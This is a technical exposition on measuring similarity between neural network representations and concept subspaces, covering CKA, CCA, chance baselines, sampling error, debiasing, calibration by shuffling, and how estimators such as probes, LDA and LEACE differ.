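Duplication is one of several changes that leave a network's output the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, all changes in a broad class of this kind affect the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating and scaling features. For example, adding a neuron with outgoing weights of zero has no effect on the output. If the neurons output zero for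 negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output the same.

Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The trained networks fell into two families that solved the task with different functions, and the Gram matrices of networks from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated. The researchers then took a network from one family, added a neuron with no effect on the output, and duplicated and rescaled that neuron. The network still computed the same function, but its Gram matrix came to resemble those of the opposite family. The correlation between two networks' Gram matrices, whether high or near zero, is therefore not enough to tell whether the networks compute the same function.

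Training may rule out many of these arrangements. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which choosing the solution with the smallest norm leaves only one possible Gram matrix, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function. Common training methods penalise large weights, which pushes networks towards such solutions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for deep linear networks, where Gram matrices track function reliably only if some constraint makes them unique. But the solution with the smallest weights and the solution with the smallest activations have different Gram matrices, so two networks that compute the same function under different constraints can still look different.

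Yamins and Nayebi propose a correction that counts each distinct feature once, at a standard size, before computing CKA. They prove that the corrected score is 1 for networks whose activations match, up to a linear map, in two successive layers, if neither network has redundant features. The correction needs a list of individual features. Their theory identifies preferred axes inside a transformer's feed-forward layers, but not in the running vector, where researchers usually look for concept subspaces.

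A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently. A CKA very close to 1 is more informative: Yamins and Nayebi prove that it guarantees a close match after a rotation and uniform scaling, and so a good linear fit. But the guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows. In the earlier example with one large component and 50 small ones, replacing all the small ones with noise left CKA at 0.98, although a linear map could then explain only half of the variance.

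### Whether an invariance is a merit

The main argument for ignoring invertible maps is that they need not affect what a network computes, because the next layer's weights can compensate for them, as Raghu and colleagues argued. The networks with duplicated features support this view, because CCA correctly treats them as equivalent and CKA does not.

Kornblith and colleagues reply that training depends on scale even if the function does not. When a network has more parameters than it needs, or when training stops early, the solution it reaches depends on the scale of its inputs. If the initial weights have no preferred direction, as with independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, applying a fixed rotation to the activations does not change the distribution of training paths, but an arbitrary linear map generally does. A measure must also ignore the arbitrary order of the neurons, as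 any measure that ignores rotations and reflections does. Kornblith and colleagues' practical objection, that a fully invariant measure fails on layers at least as wide as the number of examples, is much weaker for small concept subspaces.

Normalization in current language models is another reason to treat rotations separately. Llama models, for example, divide the running vector by its root-mean-square size before each layer uses it. A rotation does not change this size, so the surrounding weights can compensate for it exactly. Stretching a single direction changes the size by a different factor for each token, which no fixed set of weights can undo. So the argument that the next layer can compensate for any invertible map does not fully apply to the running vector.

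Invariance to rotation can hide differences that matter, however. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way rotates the input space, so CKA does not change, even though the shuffle destroys the spatial layout that image networks rely on. Conversely, adding 1,000 random features to a representation lowers CKA, although a later layer could ignore them. If the original representation has 1,000 uncorrelated features with the same variance as the random ones, the CKA between the old and new versions is √(1,000/2,000) ≈ 0.71.

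Bansal and colleagues prefer model stitching, which lets researchers choose which differences to ignore. They connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer, and measure how much accuracy the combined network loses. The test ignores only rotations if the connecting layer can only rotate its input, and ignores all linear maps if the layer can apply any of them. In one comparison between an image network trained with labels and one that learned its features without them, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but stitching never lowered accuracy by more than 3 percentage points.

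The connecting layer could in principle learn the task itself. To test for this, the researchers stitched in an untrained network and found a large loss of accuracy, especially at later layers. Stitching also takes more computation than CKA, and its result depends on the task, so a concept that does not affect accuracy on that task could disappear without changing the result.

Different questions about concepts call for different invariances. CCA is the better choice for testing whether a linear probe could read the day of the week from both models, because the answer does not depend on scale. It would miss a difference in how prominent the days are in each model, which does depend on scale. When it is unclear whether scale matters, computing both CCA and CKA on the same readings helps to show how they differ. If all the canonical correlations are close to 1 and CKA is low, the two sets of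 readings differ mainly in how much they vary along each direction. If the canonical correlations are low too, no linear map relates the readings well, although a nonlinear one still might.

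## Chance levels and sampling error

To interpret a similarity score, we need to know the score for unrelated representations and the score for two estimates of the same concept made from different data. Unrelated 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional activation space have an overlap of about 0.004. Unrelated whole layers of that width can have a CKA of 0.80 when compared on 1,000 texts.

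### Random subspaces

The expected overlap between two random k-dimensional subspaces is k/d, for the following reasons.

1. Rotating the whole activation space changes no principal angle, so we can rotate it until the first subspace is the span of e1, …, eₖ.
2. Let b be a random unit vector. Its d squared coordinates sum to 1, and all coordinates are alike, so each square has an expected value of 1/d.
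3. Projecting b onto the first subspace keeps its first k coordinates, so the squared length of the projection has an expected value of k/d.
4. The overlap score averages this squared length over the k basis vectors of the second subspace, so its expected value is also k/d.

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d, which is 0.004 for k = 16 and d = 4,096. When k is much smaller than d, the standard deviation is about √2/d, or 0.0003 here, so an overlap of 0.01 would be far outside the range expected for random subspaces.

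The closest pair of directions is closer than the average suggests. When k/d is small, the entries of AᵀB behave like k² independent normal numbers with variance 1/d. The largest singular value of a k by k matrix of independent standard normal numbers is about 2√k, so the largest cosine is about 2√(k/d). For k = 16 and d = 4,096 this is 0.125, an angle of 83 degrees. (The approximation improves as k grows, and the typical value at k = 16 is slightly lower.)

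For larger subspaces, the largest cosine expected by chance approaches 2√((k/d)(1 − k/d)), which reaches 1 when k is half of d. The 64-dimensional attention-head subspaces of GPT-2 small have a chance overlap of 64/768 = 0.083, but their largest cosine by chance is about 0.55. A smallest angle of 56 degrees between two heads is therefore no evidence that they are connected. The mean angle stays much closer to 90 degrees. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a mean angle of 88.7 degrees for random low-dimensional subspaces of a space with about 4,000 coordinates.

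If the subspaces have dimensions p and q, the expected sum of the squared cosines is pq/d. Dividing by the smaller dimension gives max(p, q)/d. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this formula to judge whether sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds find the same cluster of dictionary vectors. The last column below rescales the overlap so that chance is 0 and identity is 1, using (score − chance)/(1 − chance):

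| Model | Mean overlap between seeds | Chance level | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |

Pythia-70M has the highest raw overlap and Qwen-2.5-7B the lowest, but Qwen's clusters agree more once we allow for their size.

### Baselines that match the data

Random subspaces are a weak baseline because activations vary more in some directions than in others. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) drops the top component before comparing the covariances of different layers, because a single outlier dimension often dominates them. If two unrelated 16-dimensional concept subspaces both include such a dimension, their overlap is at least 1/16, or about 0.06, which is 16 times the chance level.

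Suppose activations vary equally in 40 of 4,096 dimensions and not at all in the rest. Every concept subspace then lies within those 40 dimensions. Two random four-dimensional subspaces within them have an expected overlap of 4/40 = 0.1, although k/d is 4/4,096 ≈ 0.001.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, random four-dimensional subspaces of the model's 5,120-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.0008. The persona subspaces for medicine and finance had an overlap of 0.51, more than 600 times as high. But for the same two areas, subspaces built from contrasts in topic overlapped by 0.49, and those built from contrasts in writing style overlapped by 0.82. The paper acknowledges that the size of the overlap is not conclusive by itself and bases its claim on a separate test.

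A stricter baseline uses random subspaces that match the data covariance, as Elsayed and colleagues did for motor cortex. We draw k random vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations and take their span. For single directions, the expected squared cosine is then roughly 1/D instead of 1/d, where D is the participation ratio. This baseline can be too strict if the compared concepts produce much of the variance, because the random subspaces will then tend to contain them.

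Shuffled labels give a baseline that also includes the effects of the estimator. We assign the concept's labels to the texts at random, then rerun the whole estimation and the overlap computation. With shuffled labels, the class means differ only by sampling noise, which is largest along the directions in which activations vary most. The resulting subspaces therefore tend towards these high-variance directions, as a real estimate from too little data would. Any dimension that the estimator returns regardless of the labels also appears in the baseline.

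Neither of these baselines shows how much two meaningful but unrelated concepts overlap. Measuring that requires subspaces for other concepts, found by the same estimator in the same layer. *Keep It CALM* compared seven categories of unsafe content with two reference groups, one of unrelated harmless categories and one of dog breeds, which form a coherent family. The angles between unsafe categories resembled those between the unrelated categories rather than those between groups of dog breeds. These reference groups are much more informative than random subspaces because they provide examples of both high and low scores.

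*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* compares its answer subspaces with random subspaces and with subspaces from independently trained models. The second baseline is probably not much stricter than the first, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates. The high-variance directions of one model need not match those of another, whereas two subspaces from the same model share the same high-variance directions.

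### Noise and the gap between eigenvalues

Even if two subspaces are truly identical, their estimates from different texts will not be. For subspaces found by principal component analysis, the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits the error. Let Σ be the true covariance matrix and Σ̂ the covariance of the sample, and keep the k leading components of each. In the form given in *DiSC* (2022), the theorem states that

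sin θₖ ≤ ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / δ.

Here θₖ is the largest principal angle between the true and estimated subspaces, and ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest singular value of the error. The gap δ is the smallest difference between any of the k leading eigenvalues of Σ and any discarded eigenvalue of Σ̂. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) interprets the bound as a ratio of noise to signal, because a wide gap makes the chosen components easy to distinguish from the rest. The gap δ is awkward to use in practice because it depends on both true and estimated eigenvalues. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) proves a version that needs only the gap in Σ.

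Suppose a weekday plane has variances of 5.0 and 4.9 along its two axes, no other direction has a variance above 1, and the error has size 0.3. The discarded eigenvalues of Σ̂ are then at most 1.3, so the gap is at least 3.6. The sine of the largest angle is at most 0.3/3.6 = 0.083, so the estimated plane is within 5 degrees of the true one.

The bound is useless for the first component alone, because the two leading variances differ by only 0.1, which is less than the error. If the error lowers the first variance by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15, the components swap places. The cosine between the true and estimated first components is then 0, although the plane they span is unchanged.

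The number of dimensions, k, should be chosen so that there is a wide gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th variances. If they are nearly equal, which of the two directions is included in the subspace depends on noise. If two estimates of a four-dimensional subspace differ in one such direction, their overlap can be only 0.75.

Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, note that the classical bound cannot be improved in the worst case but is informative only if the gap is about ten times the noise. They prove a sharper result for moderate gaps. When the variances fall off smoothly, there may be no suitable gap, and measuring the stability of a subspace directly is simpler.

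### Split-half overlap as a ceiling

To measure stability, we randomly split the texts in half, estimate the subspace from each half, compute the overlap between the two estimates, and average over several splits. This average measures how similar two estimates of the same concept are when each uses half the texts. We would not expect two different concepts, each estimated from that many texts, to score higher.

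For a single direction, the effect of noise has a simple formula. Let g be the true difference between two class means, and let each half add an independent error with an expected squared length of s. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors are usually almost perpendicular to g and to each other, so the cosine between the two estimates is about

‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + s).

If the error is as long as g itself, the cosine is 0.5, even though both halves estimate the same direction.

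*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to two directions in a model that classifies patients by risk. One direction reflects how heavily the prompt penalises false negatives, and the other how heavily it penalises false positives. The study splits the patients into halves, estimates each direction once from each half, and computes the cosine between the two estimates. It then compares the cosine between the false-negative and false-positive directions with these values instead of with 1.

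The two halves of the data must be independent. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) uses pairs of texts in English, Hausa or Yoruba, each pair consisting of a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic. It keeps each topic within one half, because a topic that appeared in both would make the sentiment directions from the two halves look more alike than they are. It also distinguishes this test from probe accuracy, because a probe can classify sentiment accurately even if another sample of texts would give quite a different direction.

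Each half contains half the texts, so the split-half score underestimates the agreement between two full-sized samples. For correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the full-sample value as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the split-half correlation. The formula also applies to the cosine above, because doubling the data halves s. A split-half cosine of 0.5 gives a full-sample estimate of 0.67.

A ceiling below 1 also affects comparisons between two concepts. Under the same assumptions, the observed cosine is the true cosine multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the full-sample values for the two directions. If both are 0.67, an observed cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.9.

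The correction can also show that a low score is not merely noise. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant context changed eight models' answers to each question in a benchmark, and found almost no correlation in these changes between models. After the Spearman–Brown correction, each model's reliability was at least 0.75 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as at least 0.22. The near-zero correlations therefore reflect a real lack of shared structure.

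The overlap score of two subspaces has no equally simple correction, because each dimension can have its own level of noise. One can instead repeat the comparison at several sample sizes and check whether the overlap levels off. *Keep It CALM* drew disjoint sets of 5, 10 and 20 phrases from each category. The principal angles between the two estimates were large for small sets and shrank as the sets grew. Unsafe categories were about as stable as harmless ones at every size, so the instability came from the number of phrases rather than from anything peculiar to unsafe content.

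Split-half overlap measures only random error. If the annoyed messages are always longer than the pleased ones, both halves will return the same mixture of sentiment and length.

### Why independent data do not score zero

Canonical correlations are cosines between subspaces of sample space, so the argument about random subspaces applies to them. If two sets of p and q normally distributed features, measured on n texts, are independent of each other, their column spaces after centring are random subspaces of a space with n − 1 dimensions. The expected mean squared canonical correlation is therefore max(p, q)/(n − 1), if neither p nor q exceeds n − 1. For two independent sets of 300 features on 500 texts, this expected value is 0.60.

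CKA needs a separate calculation. Let X and Y each contain d independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, measured on n texts, and let X and Y be independent of each other.

1. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n independent products with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its expected square is n. There are d² entries, and the numerator ‖YᵀX‖²_F is about nd².
2. The d diagonal entries of XᵀX are each about n, so their squares add up to about n²d.
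3. The remaining entries of XᵀX, roughly d² of them, each have an expected square of n, which adds about nd². Hence ‖XᵀX‖²_F is about nd(n + d), and so is ‖YᵀY‖²_F.
4. Dividing gives CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d/(n + d).

For d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, this is 4,096/5,096 = 0.80. The table compares the two measures for equally wide, unrelated data:

| Features | Texts | Mean squared canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
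|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 500 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The high CKA comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. With thousands of independent features, the dot product of a text's activation with itself is about d, while the dot product of two different texts' activations is only about √d in size. Both Gram matrices therefore have large diagonals, and this shared pattern raises CKA even though it reflects only each text's similarity to itself.

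The chance level of 0.80 is close to a worst case because it assumes equal variance in every direction. With unequal variances, the same calculation gives D/(n + D), where D is the participation ratio. If D is 100, the chance level for 1,000 texts falls to 0.09, however many coordinates the layer has. For readings from a ten-dimensional concept subspace, the chance level is at most 0.02 with 500 texts, so chance agreement is mainly a problem for whole layers.

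The bias remains when the representations really are similar. Suppose each feature in X has a correlation of 0.5 with its partner in Y, so CKA would be 0.5² = 0.25 with unlimited texts. By the same steps, the expected score from n texts is about (0.25n + d)/(n + d). For d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, this is 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for unrelated data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for any fixed number of texts, the score in this setting approaches 1 as the number of features grows, whatever the true similarity.

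### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonals cause the bias, one remedy is to leave them out. Debiased CKA sets the diagonal of both Gram matrices to zero and replaces HSIC with the estimator

HSIC_u = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKL1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where K and L now stand for the Gram matrices without their diagonals. The extra terms do the work of centring without putting anything back on the diagonal. On average, HSIC_u equals the value that an unlimited number of texts would give, so independent data score about zero. Individual scores can be negative.

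Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this correction on random numbers and on brain recordings. They first compared a random matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to others with 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply as the number of columns grew, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. For unequal widths, the chance level of ordinary CKA is √(d₁d₂/((n + d₁)(n + d₂))), which rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range.

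They then compared two image networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 of the same images. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA was almost as high for the shuffled responses as for the real ones. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled responses and slightly positive for the real ones in at least some brain areas. It also reproduced a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble the networks' lower layers and later areas resemble the upper ones. Magnetoencephalography recordings showed no similarity to the networks after debiasing, although ordinary CKA had suggested some.

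The formula for chance agreement offers a simpler explanation for ordinary CKA's high scores after shuffling than Murphy and colleagues' proposal that CKA responds partly to a general pattern in brain data. The chance level depends only on the variances of the components and the number of images, and shuffling the rows changes neither. The formula also fits the finding that independent random numbers scored higher than shuffled brain data, because measurements from neighbouring parts of the brain are correlated and so have a lower participation ratio.

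Debiasing removes most of the systematic error but not the random error, which can be very large with few texts. The four texts used earlier have an ordinary CKA of 0.27 and a debiased CKA of −0.84. Neither is a usable estimate, though the negative value is more obviously unreliable.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. It has four steps:

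1. Compute the score for the real pairing of texts.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that each text is paired with a random other text, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times or more.
3. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and take the value at the 95th percentile as a threshold, τ.
4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score was 0.85. If the threshold is just above the chance level of 0.80, the calibrated score is about 0.25, so the rescaling recovers the true value in this case. On unrelated random data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for all the measures tested, including CCA and Procrustes similarity. Calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, and calibration has the advantage of not needing a separate formula for each measure.

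Shuffling assumes that the texts are interchangeable. If a dataset contains ten sentences from each of 50 templates, shuffling single sentences breaks up the template groups and can set the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve such groups. For weekday subspaces, for example, we can also exchange texts only with others that mention the same weekday. The shuffled data then keep any agreement that comes from the weekday itself, so a real score above the threshold must reflect something more.

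Random projection gives another baseline for CKA between two subspaces of one model. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* projected the same activations onto a probe's subspace and onto random subspaces of equal dimension, and found a CKA of up to about 0.2 between the two sets of readings. The texts stayed in the same order, so the readings can be correlated through the high-variance directions they share. Shuffling the texts would destroy that correlation and give a baseline that is easier to exceed.

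### Picking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum exceeds the average chance score by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of pairs and σ measures the spread of chance scores. Deeper models thus look more similar because there are more pairs to choose from. They are also often wider, which raises the score of every pair.

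When we report the highest score among all pairs of layers from two models, the chance threshold has to account for selecting the maximum. For each shuffle, we reorder the texts in the same way for every layer of the second model, recompute the scores for all layer pairs, and record the highest. We then set the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum isn't enough, because the maximum still favours pairs that scored high by chance. In simulations with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, the uncorrected maximum grew with depth, but the corrected one did not.

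Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks improve, their representations converge, even between models of images and models of text. Gröger and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions and compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the best layer pair each time. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision models:

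| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours among the nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure is the share of each example's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance level is k/(n − 1), or 0.01 here, and doesn't depend on the width of the layers, so calibration hardly changes it.

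After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both linear CKA and shared neighbours, but the CKA results no longer support the claim that similarity increases with ability. The paper says this trend disappeared, which is a little too strong given the remaining correlation of 0.45. The RV coefficient, which is the same measure as linear CKA, fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on a subset of the models, so the values depend heavily on which models are included. Debiased CKA had already corrected for layer width, so its correlation of 0.65 before calibration probably owed much to the choice of the best layer pair.

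The models agreed on which examples are neighbours, but not on how close they are. CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel was near 1 before calibration and about 0 afterwards. With such a kernel, each example is similar only to itself, so the raw score came almost entirely from the diagonals of the two kernel matrices. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on neighbourhoods rather than distances, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

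### Why no estimator of CKA is unbiased

Debiased CKA is still biased because it divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) treat the recorded neurons as a random sample from a larger population, as they are in neuroscience, and prove that no estimator of CKA can remove this bias entirely.

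1. In the first system, every neuron responds to inputs according to the same function, φ₁. In the second, each neuron follows φ₁ with probability p and an uncorrelated function of equal variance, φ₂, otherwise.
2. The variance-weighted formula gives a true CKA of p/√(p² + (1 − p)²).
3. Suppose we record N neurons from the second system. The only information about p is the number ν that follow φ₁, which has a binomial distribution. If an estimator gives tᵥ on average when the number is ν, its expected value is the sum over ν of C(N, ν)pᵛ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵛtᵥ, where C(N, ν) is the number of ways to choose ν neurons out of N.
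4. This sum is a polynomial in p, whatever the estimator. The true CKA is not a polynomial in p, so the two cannot be equal over any range of p.

The same reasoning applies when the neurons are fixed and the texts are the random sample, as is usual with language models. Suppose each model has one feature, and the values in the first and second models are (0, 0) for half of all texts, (1, 1) for a share p/2, and (1, 0) for the rest. The true CKA is the squared correlation, p/(2 − p), while the expected value of any estimator from n texts is again a polynomial in p.

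This does not make debiased CKA useless, since its remaining bias shrinks as the sample grows. But Xiong and colleagues suggest an alternative that avoids the ratio. The Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) is the distance between the two centred Gram matrices, where CKA is the cosine between them:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L),

with each Gram matrix first divided by its number of neurons. Each term has an unbiased estimator, so the sum does too. The estimators skip every product that pairs a text with itself and, if the neurons are a sample, every product that pairs a neuron with itself.

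The same CKA score can be too high or too low, depending on whether the neurons are treated as fixed or as a sample from a larger population. Ordinary CKA is 0.80 for two independent sets of random numbers, each with 4,096 neurons and 1,000 texts. If the neurons are fixed and we add more texts, the score falls towards 0, so 0.80 is far too high. If the texts are fixed and we add more random neurons to each set, the score rises towards 1 because both Gram matrices approach the same multiple of the identity matrix, so 0.80 is too low. For concept subspaces in a language model, it is right to treat the neurons as fixed because all the coordinates are known.

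Xiong and colleagues also show that the variance of their estimate of CKD² is at most a constant times CKD² × ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂ for M inputs and N₁ and N₂ neurons. The number of dimensions in which the inputs vary does not affect this rate. The bound implies that the numbers of neurons and inputs should be roughly balanced. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.021. Using ten times as many inputs would lower ε only to 0.020, but doubling the neurons from each system would lower it to 0.011. Tests on image networks and on recordings from two monkeys showed the same pattern.

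Because CKD drops the ratio, it depends on the scale of the activations, as HSIC does. It also has no upper limit, so a single value is hard to interpret. CKD is more useful for ranking or mapping many systems. When Xiong and colleagues compared four networks and six sets of brain recordings, CKD recovered the correct order of similarities from small samples better than CKA did.

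## Whether different methods find the same subspace for one concept

A split-half test applies one estimator to two sets of texts. Two estimators can also disagree on the same texts, and more data won't necessarily reduce the disagreement, because each estimator optimises a different quantity.

### What each estimator optimises

| Estimator | Subspace | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | Span of the differences between class means | Variance between the means |
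| Multinomial probe | Span of a classifier's weight vectors | Accuracy of the predicted label probabilities |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Span of the discriminant directions | Ratio of between-class to within-class variance |
| LEACE | Range of a projector that erases the concept | Smallest change that removes all linear information about the labels |
| Principal components of contrasts | Leading components of differences between paired texts | Variance among those differences |
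| Sparse autoencoder latents | Span of the dictionary vectors that respond to the concept | Reconstruction of activations from few latents |

Some estimators with different definitions find the same subspace. Appapogu and colleagues decompose the differences between all pairs of class means. For K classes with means μᵢ and average μ̄, the sum of (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ over all pairs is K times the sum of (μᵢ − μ̄)(μᵢ − μ̄)ᵀ over all classes, so decomposing the K centred means gives the same directions in the same order. The covariance between activations and class labels, another common starting point, has the same span because its column for class c is μ_c minus the overall mean, multiplied by the share of texts in that class.

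Probe weights also need centring. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* notes that adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves the predictions unchanged. The paper subtracts the average weight vector before taking the span, so that this arbitrary vector does not add a dimension.

Class means and probes can give nearly orthogonal answers for the same concept. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in a coordinate with a within-class standard deviation of 1, and by 10 in a second, uncorrelated coordinate with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between the class means is (1, 10). LDA divides each entry by the within-class variance, which gives (1, 0.1). The cosine between these directions is 0.20, so their overlap score is only 0.04. The table shows how far apart the classes are, in within-class standard deviations, inside each subspace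 and after its removal:

| Method | Inside the subspace | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 1.41 | 0.99 |
| Class means | 1.01 | 0 |
| LEACE | 1.41 | 0 |

LDA combines the two coordinates to best separate the classes, but projecting out its direction leaves most of the difference between the class means in the second coordinate. Projecting out the mean-difference direction removes that difference entirely, though reading the concept along this direction is noisier.

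LEACE achieves both because its projector is oblique, meaning that it moves points onto the subspace along directions that aren't perpendicular to it. The projector is P = W⁻¹UUᵀW, where W whitens the activations and the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the whitened class-mean differences. The columns of W⁻¹U span the original class-mean differences, so the range of P is the class-means subspace, and LEACE changes activations only along that subspace. But Px depends on the activation x only through UᵀWx, and the rows of UᵀW span the same subspace as LDA's weights.

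Principal components of contrasts can miss the difference between class means entirely. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* subtracts the average contrast before finding the components. For example, adding a behaviour to a text might always move the activation by 5 along e1 and by a varying amount, averaging zero, along e2. The class means then differ along e1, which is the behaviour's average effect, but the first component of the centred contrasts is e2, the direction in which the effect varies between texts.

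Sparse autoencoders have a different difficulty. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that the usual penalty on the sum of latent values encourages splitting a multi-dimensional concept over many latents. For example, the penalty for reconstructing the point (0.71, 0.71) is 1.41 with latents along the two axes, but 1 with a single latent along the diagonal. Adding the diagonal latent therefore lowers the penalty even though the axes already span the plane.

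In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that responded to the names of months, although the means for the 12 months span at most 11 dimensions. They propose an autoencoder that learns groups of directions instead. On GPT-2, they tried to predict which member of a family, such as the days of the week, a text mentioned. One six-dimensional group gave 86.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.9 percent for up to six latents of the best standard autoencoder. A few latents may therefore span only part of a concept, and a larger selection can add directions that serve other concepts.

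### Information inside and outside the subspace

Naowarat and colleagues test a concept subspace with classifiers trained on the part of each activation inside it, or on the part that remains after its removal. They use four measures:

- retention, the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace, which should be high;
- leakage, the accuracy for the concept outside it, which should be low;
- purity, the error rate for a second concept inside it, which should be high;
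- interference, the error rate for that second concept outside it, which should be low.

They used one set of data to estimate the subspace, another to train the classifiers and a third to test them. In addition to gender and profession in BERT, they studied 39 phones and the identity of the speaker in HuBERT, a model of speech. The speakers in the estimation set did not appear in the other two sets. The table gives retention and then leakage, in percent:

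| Estimator | Gender | Profession | Phones | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial probe | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
| LDA | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| Class means | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| Random subspace | 60.3 / 99.1 | 53.4 / 74.3 | 57.9 / 87.6 | 7.5 / 77.4 |
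| Whole space | 99.1 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 79.9 |
| Always guessing the most common class | 53.5 | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.7 |

The subspaces found by the probe and LEACE both retain gender almost perfectly. Removing the probe's subspace leaves gender 98.7 percent readable, while removing LEACE's reduces readability to near chance. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that several distinct subspaces can each retain a concept well because the model stores it redundantly. They did not compute principal angles between the estimates, but the two subspaces must differ because removing them leaves different amounts of gender information.

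The algebra of LEACE explains the pattern in the table. LEACE's retention is within 0.1 points of LDA's for all four concepts, and its leakage is within 0.4 points of the class means' leakage. LEACE and the class means remove the same subspace, so LEACE's advantage over the class means comes from how it reads the concept.

LEACE guarantees zero leakage only on the data used to estimate it. On new data, classifiers still identified phones with 29.6 percent accuracy, compared with 7.8 percent for guessing. Leakage was much worse for speakers, at 54.4 percent accuracy. The means of 40 speakers span at most 39 dimensions, and 40 new speakers can differ along other directions. When the researchers estimated the speaker subspace from the same speakers they used to train the classifiers, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

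The choice of estimator also affects how separate two concepts appear. Gender could be read from the class-means profession subspace with an error of 0.8 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for the probe's subspace and 26.6 percent for LEACE's. The class-means error is probably so low because professions differ in their share of women, so differences between profession means include gender. Removing the class-means or LEACE subspace raised the gender error from about 1 to 15 percent, while removing the probe's subspace did not raise it.

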